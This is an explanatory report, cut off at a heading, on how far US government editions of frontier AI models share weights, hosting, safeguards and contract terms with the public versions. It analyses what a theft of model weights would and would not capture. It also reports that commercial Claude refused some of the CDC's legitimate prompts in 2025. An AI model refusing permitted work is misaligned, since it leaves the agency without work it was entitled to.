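# How much government editions of frontier AI models share with the public versions

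## What a government edition is made of

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The companies that train them sell them to the public, mostly as chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. These companies also supply government editions, which public bodies buy under a separate name or on separate terms. A government edition may or may not run exactly the same model that the public uses. Most of the public evidence about these editions comes from the United States.

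Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training; with suitable software to run them, they are the model. What a copy of a public chatbot's weights would reveal about the version that a ministry or an army uses depends on which parts the two versions share. A chatbot in service has many parts besides its weights.

### Seven layers

A deployed model comes apart into seven layers:

1. *Pretrained weights* are the numbers as they stand after the first and broadest stage of training, in which the developer has a network predict a vast body of text, code and other material. Most of the model's general knowledge comes from this stage.
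2. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model, to change its behaviour or add specialist skill. It includes refusal training, which makes the model itself decline certain requests. Fine-tuning usually works by altering the numbers from the first stage, so its effects are in the weights as well.
3. The *system prompt* is a standing text of instructions that the operator puts in front of every conversation: what role to play, what tone to take, which tools are at hand. An operator can rewrite it in minutes and leave the weights alone.
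4. *Runtime safeguards* are filters, classifiers and monitors that run beside the model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), described two versions of this layer while deciding a case between Anthropic and the US Defense Department. On commercial Claude the safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene, whereas Claude Gov has a limited monitor that scores prompts for risk and cannot intervene.
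5. *Connected data and tools* are the documents, search engines and programs that the model can consult or operate. The military's copy of Gemini uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and hands them to the model before it answers, and it checks answers against Google Search. Anthropic's *Claude for Government* help pages cover web search and connectors to outside services.
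6. *Hosting* is the computers and network on which the model runs, together with their accreditation, the official approval to hold a given kind of data. A former defense official gave Nextgov, for *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), a list of what this takes on a military platform: finding the computing power, keeping track of users and their security conditions, compiling the data that the model will use and anticipating their requests. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment, and the National Security Agency looks for ways that an attacker could get in or the model could get out.
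7. *Contract terms* include the usage policy, which sets out what the customer may use the model for. Anthropic's policy for defense work was looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 it permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Someone who steals a model's weights gets only the first two of the seven layers, pretraining and fine-tuning. Both are already combined in the stolen checkpoint, which is one saved, fixed version of the weights. If the government edition runs the same checkpoint, both layers are identical. If the developer trained the government edition further, that edition has a different checkpoint, and the thief has only the model it was trained from.

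The other five layers are elsewhere. The system prompt is configuration on the operator's servers, and the safeguards are separate programs, some of them models with their own weights. The connected documents belong to the customer. The usage policy is only a written document. In Anthropic's case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said that the company has no technical means of enforcing its policy on the Defense Department and cannot directly see how the department uses the model. Of the three protections the court counted on commercial Claude (training, real-time safeguards and the usage policy), a stolen checkpoint would include only the training.

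Some of what a theft would not capture is already public. Agencies and vendors advertise accreditations, and litigation has put part of Anthropic's defense policy on the record. This public information adds nothing to the harm a theft would do.

### What the accreditations certify

Two American schemes set security levels for the hosting layer. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) approves cloud services for federal agencies, and FedRAMP High is its strictest baseline for services that hold unclassified data. The Defense Department uses its own Impact Levels (IL). IL4 and IL5 cover controlled unclassified information, which Military Times describes as sensitive government information that is not classified but still requires specific safeguards. IL6 covers information classified as Secret.

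Neither scheme examines the weights. The certificates are for cloud services, and Anthropic's *Public Sector FAQs* (2026) says that "AI models are software components, not cloud services." In practice, a new model inherits the approval of the cloud that hosts it. Anthropic's *Model availability in Claude for Government* (2026) tells agencies to expect no separate FedRAMP audit when a new Claude model arrives, because the authorization belongs to Google's infrastructure. Companies and courts often describe these approvals less precisely. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its models "are certified for FedRAMP High", and the Northern District court wrote of an authorization for "Claude". An IL5 authorization is evidence about where a model runs, but not about whether its weights match the public ones.

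### The main editions

GenAI.mil is the Defense Department's web portal for generative AI on unclassified work, and it opened on 9 December 2025 with Gemini for Government as its only tool, as announced in the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). By the end of August 2026 more than 1.7 million people had used it, out of over 3 million personnel, according to the Department of War. (The two department names mean the same body. President Trump rebranded it by executive order in 2025, but a formal change of name needs an act of Congress.)

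The table lists six American products. The date is that of the public announcement or launch unless the entry gives another.

| Edition | Maker | Date | Customers | Host | Data level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Gov | OpenAI | January 2025 | US government agencies | The agency's own Microsoft Azure or Azure Government cloud | Sensitive unclassified, subject to the agency's own authorization |
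| Claude Gov | Anthropic | In Defense Department use from March 2025; announced June 2025 | US national security agencies | Amazon's cloud (AWS) and partner platforms | Classified |
| Claude for Government | Anthropic | Offered to all three federal branches in August 2025 | Federal bodies and contractors | Google Cloud's Vertex AI | FedRAMP High |
| Gemini for Government | Google | August 2025; on GenAI.mil from December 2025 | Federal agencies, including the Defense Department | Google's accredited commercial cloud | FedRAMP High; IL5 on GenAI.mil |
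| ChatGPT Mil | OpenAI | 31 August 2026 | Defense Department personnel | An authorized government cloud, which OpenAI has not named | IL5 |
| Grok for Government | Starshield AI | 31 August 2026, on GenAI.mil | Defense Department personnel | Not named in the launch announcement | IL5 |

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025) said that agencies could manage the IL5 and FedRAMP High frameworks more easily by hosting the product themselves. It did not say that ChatGPT Gov was accredited under either. OpenAI was then still working towards FedRAMP accreditation for ChatGPT Enterprise, its managed product for large organisations. The present standing of ChatGPT Gov is unclear. In September 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, announced new terms with OpenAI that halve the price of usage across ChatGPT models, including those in FedRAMP-authorized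 environments. The announcement did not mention ChatGPT Gov by name.

Gemini for Government could be called "special" even if its models are the same as the public ones. In *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, an article for the Pentagon's news service, Lopez called the Gemini on GenAI.mil the department's "special version". GSA had described the offering as Google's accredited commercial cloud services, Gemini models and agents. These descriptions can both be true if "special" refers to the hosting and the tools.

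It is also unclear whether ChatGPT Mil has its own weights. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) promised "a custom version of ChatGPT", with safeguards in both the model and the platform, and with data that stays inside the government environment. A defense official told Nextgov that the department's sensitive material "cannot be on a commercial model" and that the product is therefore separate from the commercial one. The official explained this separation as building "in a separate sort of environment", which describes hosting, although the first quote alone seems to be about weights. The explanation is equally consistent with a public checkpoint on government computers and a model of the department's own.

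The department credits the Grok edition to Starshield AI, although its December 2025 agreement for systems based on the Grok family of models was with xAI. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that both new arrivals have cleared IL5. The department had also meant to add Claude, but a dispute over the usage policy, the seventh layer, was enough to keep it off the platform, whatever its weights.

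### Claude Gov and Claude for Government

Anthropic has two government products with easily confused names. Claude Gov is a set of models for national security users. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) described them as custom models "built exclusively" for those customers, with access limited to people who work in classified environments. Claude for Government is an application for sensitive but unclassified work, and it runs Anthropic's commercial models. Anthropic's *Offering expanded Claude access across all three branches of the U.S. government* (2025) announced its sale to executive, legislative and judicial bodies for one dollar. GSA (2025) also used the name Claude for Government, and Anthropic's *Responsible AI that meets government needs* lists the two as separate products.

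The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California used "Claude Gov" for two different products in the same order. On one page, the name means the dedicated models that the Defense Department had been using since March 2025. Two pages later, the court wrote that Anthropic and GSA had agreed in August 2025 to deliver "Claude Gov" to all three branches of government, but that agreement was for the civilian product. A reader who took the second passage literally would wrongly conclude that congressional staff and court clerks use a model made for intelligence agencies. Anthropic's product pages are the better guide here, and the rest of this report keeps the two names separate.

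Anthropic has said that Claude is available at IL6, in Amazon's cloud region for Secret data, but not whether that means the Claude Gov models, the commercial ones or both. March 2025 is also only a starting date for Claude Gov. Early in 2026, according to Vincent, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered its personnel to remove the company's products from national security systems. The Northern District court held the measures unlawful on 27 August. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that an appeals court then upheld the Pentagon's designation on 25 September. It is unclear whether the department still runs the models or has removed every copy.

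Plenty of government work doesn't use a government edition. Los Alamos National Laboratory has used ChatGPT Enterprise for scientific research, and Anthropic recommends its ordinary Claude Enterprise for most state and local bodies. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the general commercial model of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access. Where an agency uses the commercial model, the first two layers are the same as the public version's, and anyone who steals that model's weights also has the agency's model.

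Three positions on the editions in the table are worth testing. The first is that a government edition is normally the public model running on different computers, so anyone who stole the public weights would also have the government's model. The second is that some editions may be different models because their makers trained them further for the customer, in which case the thief would have a close relative of the model in use. The third is that isolation matters more than shared weights, because a copy of the weights gives no access to the government's data, its users' conversations or the running system.

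## The case that the government edition is the public model hosted elsewhere

The best support for the view that agencies use the public model on different computers comes from the makers' technical documentation, and Google's is the most detailed. American cloud companies commonly run a separate government cloud, such as Microsoft's Azure Government or Amazon's AWS GovCloud, with data centres and networks reserved for public bodies. Rison and Hin (2025) wrote in *Gemini in Workspace apps and the Gemini app are first to achieve FedRAMP High authorization* that Google instead delivers the same cloud to its commercial and government customers, in contrast to other providers' dedicated "Gov Clouds".

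Their post is about Workspace, Google's office suite, and the Gemini app, and it came out five months before Gemini for Government. Dahut (2025) wrote in *Introducing ‘Gemini for Government’* that the newer product also runs on Google's commercial cloud, and Google Cloud (2025) repeated this for the version on GenAI.mil. According to Google Cloud's *FedRAMP overview*, the product's FedRAMP High approval is part of the general Google Cloud package, which Google classes as "Public cloud". That package has been certified since December 2019, four years before Google released its first Gemini model.

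Google holds a second certification for Gemini for Government at FedRAMP's Low level, which covers information that an agency could publish. Google Cloud describes the models in this version as "Generally available Gemini models". Gemini for Government is turned on in an agency's subscription settings, and the subscription includes the Standard Edition of Gemini Enterprise, the workplace product that Google also sells to companies.

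Google could keep a second checkpoint in the same building and send only government requests to it, so a shared cloud doesn't prove shared weights. The list of models is better evidence that the two editions use the same weights.

### Google's list of models

Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government*, the setup manual for administrators, has a table showing the status of 21 models under FedRAMP High, the Impact Levels, and the separate rules for arms-export data and criminal-justice data. Google marked the manual as reviewed on 24 September 2026 but has evidently updated the table since, because it includes a model that was not available to developers until October.

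Eight of the 21 models are Google's own. Each is listed with a product identifier, the text a programmer types to select a model. Most of these identifiers also appear in Google's documentation for the Gemini API, which any outside developer can use to build on Google's models. The table below compares the eight identifiers with those in the public API, with dates from the API's change log.

| Identifier in the government guide | Status in the public Gemini API |
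|---|---|
| gemini-4-argon | Generally available since 13 October 2026 |
| gemini-3.8-flash | Generally available since 2 September 2026 |
| gemini-3.7-flash | Replaced on 8 October 2026; requests go to gemini-3.8-flash |
| gemini-3.6-flash | Generally available since 21 July 2026 |
| gemini-3.5-flash | Replaced on 8 October 2026; requests go to gemini-3.6-flash |
| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | Generally available since 21 July 2026 |
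| gemini-3.1-flash-image | Generally available since 28 May 2026; Google advises moving to a newer model |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Generally available since 7 May 2026 |

Six of the eight Gemini models in the government guide match a current public model, and the other two were public until October. Google Cloud's *Google models*, the list for ordinary customers, includes all eight under the same names, even the two that Google has replaced in the Gemini API. The government list is mainly a shorter version of the public one, without the models for live speech, music and video or those still in preview.

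The other 13 entries are Anthropic's, from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Opus 5.5. Google lists each under its commercial name, followed by "on Google Cloud", and none is called Claude Gov. This is consistent with Anthropic's account of Claude for Government.

Earlier editions of the guide did not list model identifiers, but they stated the principle more directly. In November 2025 Google Cloud listed the models in a single line, "Generally available Gemini models", with approval for both FedRAMP High and IL4. By July 2026 it had narrowed this to most of the generally available models. A Google model qualified if the company could serve it from endpoints inside the United States and commit to keeping the data there. Both conditions concern location, and the guide does not require a model to be retrained before agencies can use it.

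### What differs in Gemini for Government

Before an agency can use the commercial product, its administrators must still put everything inside an Assured Workloads folder, a container in Google Cloud that enforces a chosen set of compliance rules. The rules require the application to be located in the United States. Only Cloud Storage, for files, and BigQuery, for large tables, are authorized to store the agency's own data, and both must be in the same folder.

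The features also differ in approval status. Some are available at both FedRAMP High and IL4. Others are approved for FedRAMP High but await IL4 approval from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA). A third set has neither approval, and administrators must switch these features off or accept the risk. The table gives examples of each. "Grounding" means that the software looks up outside information to support an answer.

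| Standing | Examples |
|---|---|
| Authorized for FedRAMP High and IL4 | Autocomplete, document uploads, choice of model by the user, Web Grounding for Enterprise |
| Authorized for FedRAMP High, under DISA review for IL4 | Deep Research agent, building agents without code, image generation, connectors to Gmail and Google Drive, Canvas |
| Unauthorized, to be switched off | Prompt gallery, grounding with Google Maps and with ordinary Google Search, the Imagen and Veo media models, personalization and memory |

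The middle group also includes Model Armor, a filter that runs beside the model. Some unauthorized features cannot be turned off. In 2025 Google Cloud warned that using them would make the deployment non-compliant. It now recommends a risk assessment first and still advises agencies to train their staff not to use them.

None of this requires different weights. Deep Research, for example, is a program that has the model search, read and write in many steps. An office at IL4 can't use the program until DISA approves it, but the underlying model's abilities don't change. Nearly everything in the guide concerns hosting, connected tools or safeguards.

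Even if Google supplied the public model, an agency could end up with different weights by fine-tuning it. Dahut wrote that agencies can tune their own models through Google's cloud platform. But in July 2026 Google Cloud listed its tuning service as still waiting for DISA's approval, so this route was at least partly closed to defense users.

### ChatGPT Gov

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Gov in January 2025 as a "tailored version of ChatGPT". OpenAI tailored the application and its hosting. Each agency hosts the application itself, and the application sends every prompt to a model in Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which hosts OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers. The model at launch was GPT-4o, which OpenAI called its flagship.

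ChatGPT Gov gave users many of the features of ChatGPT Enterprise, including saved and shared conversations, file uploads, custom chatbots for colleagues and an administrator's console. It had the same usage policies as other OpenAI services, so its contract terms were also close to the public product's. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Gov for federal agency use* reported that the product brought the capabilities of the public model to government-approved clouds.

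OpenAI still offers ChatGPT Gov under that name, listing it on its current page for government customers as the self-hosted option on Azure OpenAI. ChatGPT Gov isn't in the page's table of accreditations by product, which makes sense if each agency has to authorize its own installation. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026) dates a FedRAMP certification for a government version of ChatGPT to January 2025. This looks like a mistake, since the outlet's own launch report quoted an OpenAI employee saying the authorization was still in progress.

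OpenAI's current page doesn't name the model behind ChatGPT Gov, but Microsoft's documentation narrows the possibilities for agencies that use Azure Government. In mid-2026 the chat and reasoning models there were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.1 and o3-mini. Microsoft planned to retire GPT-4o on 1 October 2026 and suggested GPT-4.1 as its replacement. In September Microsoft added the three GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna), as announced in its *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models in Azure Government* (2026).

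If Microsoft kept to its schedule, a ChatGPT Gov installation in Azure Government no longer runs the GPT-4o it launched with. It could be running GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.6, but a model's availability on the platform doesn't show that ChatGPT Gov uses it. Agencies may also install the product in Microsoft's commercial cloud, which has its own selection of models and retirement dates.

Microsoft's lists are more precise than Google's in that they give a version date for most models. The GPT-4.1 in Azure Government, for instance, is version 2025-04-14. Microsoft's retirement table for two older models, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and the July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini, gives each version one row, with separate columns for the public cloud and Azure Government. Microsoft planned to fully retire both versions from Azure Government by 31 March 2026, but to let some public-cloud customers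 keep them until October. The layout suggests that Microsoft regards each version as a single model hosted in two places.

The same documentation shows how a model can seem different even when its weights are the same. GPT-4.1 can take in about a million tokens (pieces of words) at once, but Microsoft lists that length as unavailable in Azure Government and caps standard deployments there at 128,000. The operator sets such a cap in the serving software, without retraining the model.

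There is some sign of the same practice at the classified level. Microsoft's announcement of GPT-5.2 for its Secret cloud linked to the ordinary GPT-5.2 catalogue page for more information. The link is weak evidence about the weights, but a separately trained model would normally need its own description.

### OpenAI's accredited version of ChatGPT Enterprise

OpenAI's clearest statement is about a different product, ChatGPT Enterprise and the company's API, which gained approval in April 2026 at FedRAMP Moderate, the baseline below High. OpenAI (2026) announced that agencies could use its most powerful models there, including GPT-5.5, and promised to keep narrowing the gap with the commercial products. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, has a short list of models available through the FedRAMP API, which includes all of the "flagship" GPT models in the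 commercial API.

The remaining differences resemble Google's. Programs must send requests to a separate government address. ChatGPT on the web supports only chat mode and searches a stored copy of the web instead of the live one. Specialized models for images, speech and life science are not yet available.

The timing of the GPT-5.6 release also suggests a shared model. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that federal customers of the accredited product got the GPT-5.6 models one day after their public release on 9 July 2026. One day is too short to train and test a government version of the released model. OpenAI could have prepared one beforehand, since selected partners had the models from late June. But it would then have had two versions of each of the three models to maintain from the first week, and its help page describes only one set.

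This product is also much easier to get than ChatGPT Gov, because an agency doesn't have to host it. In August 2025, GSA made the ordinary ChatGPT Enterprise available for one dollar per agency (GSA, 2025). By late July 2026, several GPT-5.6 models were open to all staff of the Department of Health and Human Services, according to a source quoted by Nextgov/FCW.

### How strong the evidence is

Documents like these show that a maker offers a model of the same name to both groups of customers. The claim about theft is stronger: it says that the numbers in the two copies are the same, or nearly so. Evidence for that claim comes in four grades, from weakest to strongest:

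1. *A shared name.* Both products offer "GPT-5.6 Sol", for example. A name identifies a product, and the maker can change what is behind it.
2. *A shared identifier with a version date.* A label such as "gpt-4.1, version 2025-04-14" refers to one release, which leaves much less room for two different checkpoints.
3. *An explicit statement by the developer* that the government product runs the commercial model. The developer knows which weights it serves, and a false statement to a federal customer could cost it the contract.
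4. *A published checksum or an independent test.* A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if even one number in the file changes. An independent tester would instead send the same prompts to both services many times and compare the answers statistically.

Google's identifiers specify a release but carry no date, and the model behind an identifier can change. Google tells developers that its stable models "usually don't change", but since 8 October the Gemini API has answered requests for gemini-3.7-flash with gemini-3.8-flash. Google Cloud still listed Gemini 3.7 Flash as a separate model later that month, and the government guide lists it too. If Google Cloud was still serving the older model, the same identifier led to different weights depending on which Google service received the request.

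Two copies with the same identifier could also differ because one is compressed. Operators often store weights with fewer digits of precision so that the model needs less memory and runs faster. This changes the numbers, so a checksum would show a mismatch. The difference hardly matters to a thief, because someone with the full-precision weights could make a compressed copy that behaves much like the original.

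It would matter much more if a maker fine-tuned a model for government customers and kept using the public name. Google's commercial list includes Gemini 4 Argon Cyber Permissive, a variant for defensive cybersecurity that only approved customers can use. Google gave that variant its own name, and it isn't among the models in the government guide. This suggests that Google labels its variants, although a list of announced variants can't rule out an unannounced one.

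The products compare as follows.

| Product | Strongest evidence of shared weights | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini for Government | Google's statement that it uses generally available Gemini models, with matching identifiers | Whether a copy has been altered under the same identifier |
| Claude for Government | Anthropic's statement that it runs commercial models, with commercial names in Google's guide | Whether a copy has been altered under the same name |
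| ChatGPT Gov at launch | OpenAI's statement that it included GPT-4o | Which dated version of GPT-4o each agency ran |
| ChatGPT Gov now | Dated versions of OpenAI models in Azure Government | Which model the application uses |
| ChatGPT Enterprise under FedRAMP | OpenAI's statement that the API has every flagship model of the commercial one | Whether a copy has been altered under the same name |

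For all of these except today's ChatGPT Gov, the evidence includes an explicit statement by the developer, which is good evidence for the ordinary case. But the statements are about models, and no developer promises in them that the weights are identical number for number. For today's ChatGPT Gov, the evidence is an inference that an application built on Microsoft's catalogue runs a model from that catalogue. This is very likely true, but it doesn't identify which public checkpoint a thief would need.

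### Why a maker would keep one model

Rison and Hin said Google uses a shared cloud so that government agencies get the same features and capacity as commercial customers, at the same pace. They also credited the shared design with speeding up the FedRAMP approval. The same reasoning applies to model weights. Because a new model inherits its cloud's approval, the maker can offer it to agencies without building anything new.

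A separate government model would be hard to keep current. Between 19 May and 2 September 2026, Google released four versions of its Flash model, from 3.5 to 3.8. If it had maintained a separate government version, it would have had to repeat the extra training and safety tests for each release or let that version fall behind. It would also have needed separate computers to run the government version, and engineers to check whether a fault reported by an agency also affected the public one. There are many federal users, but they are a small group compared with the public market that pays for the original model.

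These costs are a strong argument against training a government model from scratch, but a weaker one against fine-tuning, which uses a small fraction of the computing power of the original training. A customer with enough money, and with work that the public model refuses or does badly, could make the extra effort worthwhile, as Anthropic evidently concluded when it built Claude Gov.

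## The case that some government editions are different models

Claude Gov is the best-documented case of a developer training a separate model for a government. Anthropic described the models themselves as different from the ones it sells to everyone else, both in a 2025 product announcement and in a 2026 lawsuit. The names of OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government also suggest separate models, but the descriptions of those products are much vaguer.

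### What Anthropic changed in Claude Gov

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, US defense and intelligence agencies were using Claude in 2024, before the Defense Department started using Claude Gov. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its case against the department, says partnerships that began in 2024 brought Claude into classified systems. Some users of those systems may therefore have worked for months with a version of Claude that Anthropic hadn't made specially for them.

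Anthropic built Claude Gov in response to feedback from these customers, and claimed four improvements when it announced the models in June 2025. The table lists each one with the layers of a chatbot, other than the model, that might produce the same effect.

| Claimed improvement | Could something other than new weights produce it? |
|---|---|
| Refuses less when the material is classified | Partly: different standing instructions or a looser filter can also reduce refusals |
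| Understands intelligence and defense documents better | Partly: connected documents can supply the missing context |
| Is more proficient in languages and dialects that matter to national security | Hardly: a model usually needs training examples to get much better at a dialect |
| Interprets complex cybersecurity data better | Partly: analysis software can do some of the work |

The claim about languages is the strongest hint of extra training, but the announcement described the models only as "custom" and "built" for their customers, and never mentioned fine-tuning. In the complaint, however, Anthropic listed work on "a custom fine-tuned version of Claude developed for classified networks" among Claude's defense uses. If this is accurate, the model has its own checkpoint. The sentence doesn't use the name Claude Gov, but a few paragraphs later the complaint introduces Claude Gov as a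 set of specialized models for national security, and Anthropic limits access to them to people in classified environments. The two descriptions almost certainly refer to the same models.

The complaint also gives examples of requests that Claude Gov is less likely to refuse: handling classified documents, supporting military operations and analysing threats. Anthropic said in the complaint that it had developed neither Claude nor Claude Gov to wage lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight.

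These claims all come from Anthropic, which had reason to stress the differences because in 2025 it was selling a product and in 2026 it was showing a court how much it had done for national security. Neither the announcement nor the complaint's description of Claude Gov includes a benchmark score or a comparison with commercial Claude on the same tasks.

Cloud providers and the Defense Department evaluate each new Claude model before approving it for operational use, according to the Northern District court. The testers give it prompts that imitate real work, then compare its behavior with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the evaluations. Such tests could show how much better Claude Gov is than the commercial model if the department ran them on both, but the court reported no results.

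The court record supports the claim that separate models exist. The court listed the description of Claude Gov as "dedicated models for national security users" among the undisputed facts. This is better evidence than a press release because the Defense Department, Anthropic's opponent in the case, did not dispute it. The court made no finding on the four improvements.

Anthropic did not name Claude Gov's parent model in either document. It refers to "models" in the plural, so there may be several parents. When Anthropic sued in March 2026, its newest public models were Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, released the month before. The complaint's description of Claude Gov doesn't mention a version of either.

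Claude Gov can also differ from the current public model because it is older. The court accepted that a deployed Claude is static. Anthropic can't update it like ordinary software, and has to train a new model to replace it completely. The cloud provider and the department then run their tests again. Unless Anthropic prepares a government version alongside each public release, some of Claude Gov's differences from the newest public Claude will come from being based on an older model.

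### The CDC's refused prompts

In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The Northern District court attributed the refusals to the agency's use of the commercial model rather than "a specially tailored Claude Gov model".

Once Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with outside partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's mission and expertise. The repair took a while, and Anthropic described the issue as "almost resolved" in an email during its contract talks with the Defense Department, which ran from December 2025 to March 2026. The government's lawyers later brought up the episode repeatedly in their briefs. The court found no sign in the record that the CDC blamed the problem on malice or negligence by Anthropic, or was unhappy with the outcome.

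The episode is good evidence about behavior. A federal agency found that the commercial model would not do some of its legitimate work, a problem Anthropic says it reduced in Claude Gov. But the court did not report that anyone had tried the same prompts on Claude Gov, so it is only an inference that the government model would have answered them.

The episode is much weaker evidence about weights, because the court's account doesn't specify whether Claude's training or a separate safeguard stopped the CDC's prompts, or what the prompts were about.

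The remedy is just as ambiguous. The court quoted Anthropic as working to "enable use of the model", which suggests that Anthropic kept the same Claude and changed something around it, such as a filter setting or the standing instructions. If so, the CDC got a more permissive Claude without new weights, which would count against the idea that agencies need a special model. But the phrase could also describe a switch to a different checkpoint.

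### ChatGPT Mil

OpenAI promised the Defense Department "a custom version of ChatGPT", but the department itself has put more emphasis on what is familiar. MeriTalk reported that ChatGPT Mil launched on GenAI.mil with commercial features including chat, files, projects and custom GPTs, with more to follow. In a press release quoted in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the department promised "a familiar commercial experience" that was "tailored to warfighter needs".

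ChatGPT is an application, and OpenAI's models have separate names, such as GPT-5.6 Sol. A custom version of ChatGPT can therefore be a custom application running an ordinary model. OpenAI already uses "custom" this way for custom GPTs, one of the features on the list, which are assistants that users set up with instructions and files, without any model training.

OpenAI and the department have mostly described changes to the application and its hosting. OpenAI doesn't train its models on the department's data, so ordinary use by soldiers isn't gradually producing a military version of the model. OpenAI mentioned safeguards in the model as well as in the platform, but its public models also have safeguards trained into them.

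OpenAI has little reason to train a separate model for the intended work. A person familiar with how people use OpenAI's products told Quiroz-Gutierrez that most military work is unclassified, and that much of it is routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. Public ChatGPT can already do such work. Claude Gov's customers, by contrast, had complained specifically about refusals on classified material.

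Some press coverage suggests that some government editions are different models. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, called the models on GenAI.mil "government-tuned". An engineer would take that to mean further training, but the article describes none and gives no model versions, so Vincent probably just meant "adapted".

The same article shows how a government product can seem very different for reasons unrelated to its weights. One official, who pays for Claude at home, told Vincent that 20 minutes of work there took four hours on government systems. On GenAI.mil, the official lacked three tools: API access, a way to build agents and a connection to an email inbox. The official was also comparing different companies' products, so this is not evidence of whether ChatGPT Mil differs from public ChatGPT.

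"Custom" probably refers to ChatGPT Mil's application and settings. Neither OpenAI's wording nor the defense official's remark about keeping sensitive material off commercial models rules out a fine-tuned model. But Anthropic described specific changes to its model, and the descriptions of ChatGPT Mil contain nothing comparable.

### Grok for Government

According to MeriTalk, the launch announcement for Grok for Government also lists "deep-thinking inference", three reasoning modes (auto, fast and expert), customizable workspaces, persistent projects, and reusable "playbooks" for storing an organisation's know-how. Inference means running a trained model. The reasoning modes probably control how long the model works on an answer, or which of several models responds. Workspaces and playbooks sound like parts of the application.

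The Starshield AI name isn't evidence of a separate model. Quiroz-Gutierrez named Elon Musk's SpaceXAI as the company that runs Grok, and a separate company or brand for government sales doesn't need its own model. Google's public sector business, for example, doesn't need one.

None of this shows that Grok for Government has its own weights. The evidence that it shares the public weights is also thinner than for Gemini, because the launch descriptions don't name a Grok version that could be matched with a public release. The department's earlier agreement with xAI was for systems based on the Grok "family" of models, which could mean the public model or a fine-tuned variant. The public model is more likely, mainly because xAI would have had reason to advertise a special one.

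### Models on classified networks

The different-model argument ought to be strongest on classified networks, where customers do the most unusual work. Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the Defense Department's classified systems when Anthropic sued. The department set out to replace it after a dispute with Anthropic over usage terms. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic sues Pentagon over AI blacklisting* reported that OpenAI had a new deal within hours of the break, and that xAI was also understood to have clearance for classified systems. By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

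Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, described the results to Vincent and other reporters in September. He said users of Maven, an intelligence and data platform operated by Palantir, liked "the newer versions" of ChatGPT better than Anthropic's product and found Grok much faster than both. He didn't specify model versions. "Newer versions" is consistent with OpenAI's ordinary releases, and Vincent wrote that the Pentagon uses commercial frontier models on both classified and unclassified systems. Grok's speed doesn't identify its weights, because the same weights run faster on better hardware.

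Microsoft links GPT-5.2 in its Secret cloud to the model's ordinary catalogue page. This is still the most specific evidence, and it suggests that the government and public editions share a checkpoint, at least for that one model.

There is a decent argument that some government editions are different models. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract permit "any lawful use". But a contract can allow requests that the model has learned to refuse, as the CDC's experience suggests. A company that accepted Hegseth's terms and then supplied its public checkpoint could soon get complaints from officers whose lawful requests the model refused. Fine-tuning is one solution, and it would produce a different model. The company could first try different instructions or looser filters, which would be cheaper.

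In July 2025 the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded agreements worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, money that could have paid for special models. Anthropic said its agreement would eventually lead to a prototype AI service made specifically for the department, and described the other three agreements as similar. But such a service can run on an ordinary model, and the office presented the awards as part of a "commercial-first approach".

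The evidence on these products is uneven.

| Product | What the maker or the department has described | What this implies about the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | A fine-tuned model that refuses less and has better specialist skills | They differ from the public weights, if Anthropic's account is right; the parent is unnamed |
| ChatGPT Mil | Commercial features in a secure environment, with separate data | Unclear, but the description fits a public checkpoint |
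| Grok for Government | Reasoning modes, workspaces and playbooks | Unclear, but the description fits a public checkpoint |
| OpenAI models on classified networks | "Newer versions" of ChatGPT on Maven; GPT-5.2 in Microsoft's Secret cloud | Probably shared for GPT-5.2; unclear for Maven |
| Grok on classified networks | Faster responses than Claude or ChatGPT on Maven | Unclear |
| Google models on classified networks | Tests as a replacement for Claude | Unclear |

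OpenAI and xAI have not said that they offer special models on GenAI.mil. This is modest evidence that they don't, because both companies are competing for users there and a model trained for soldiers would be a selling point. Their silence is much weaker evidence about classified networks, because a developer might not be allowed to describe a model it had trained for them.

### The objection that a fine-tuned Claude is still mostly Claude

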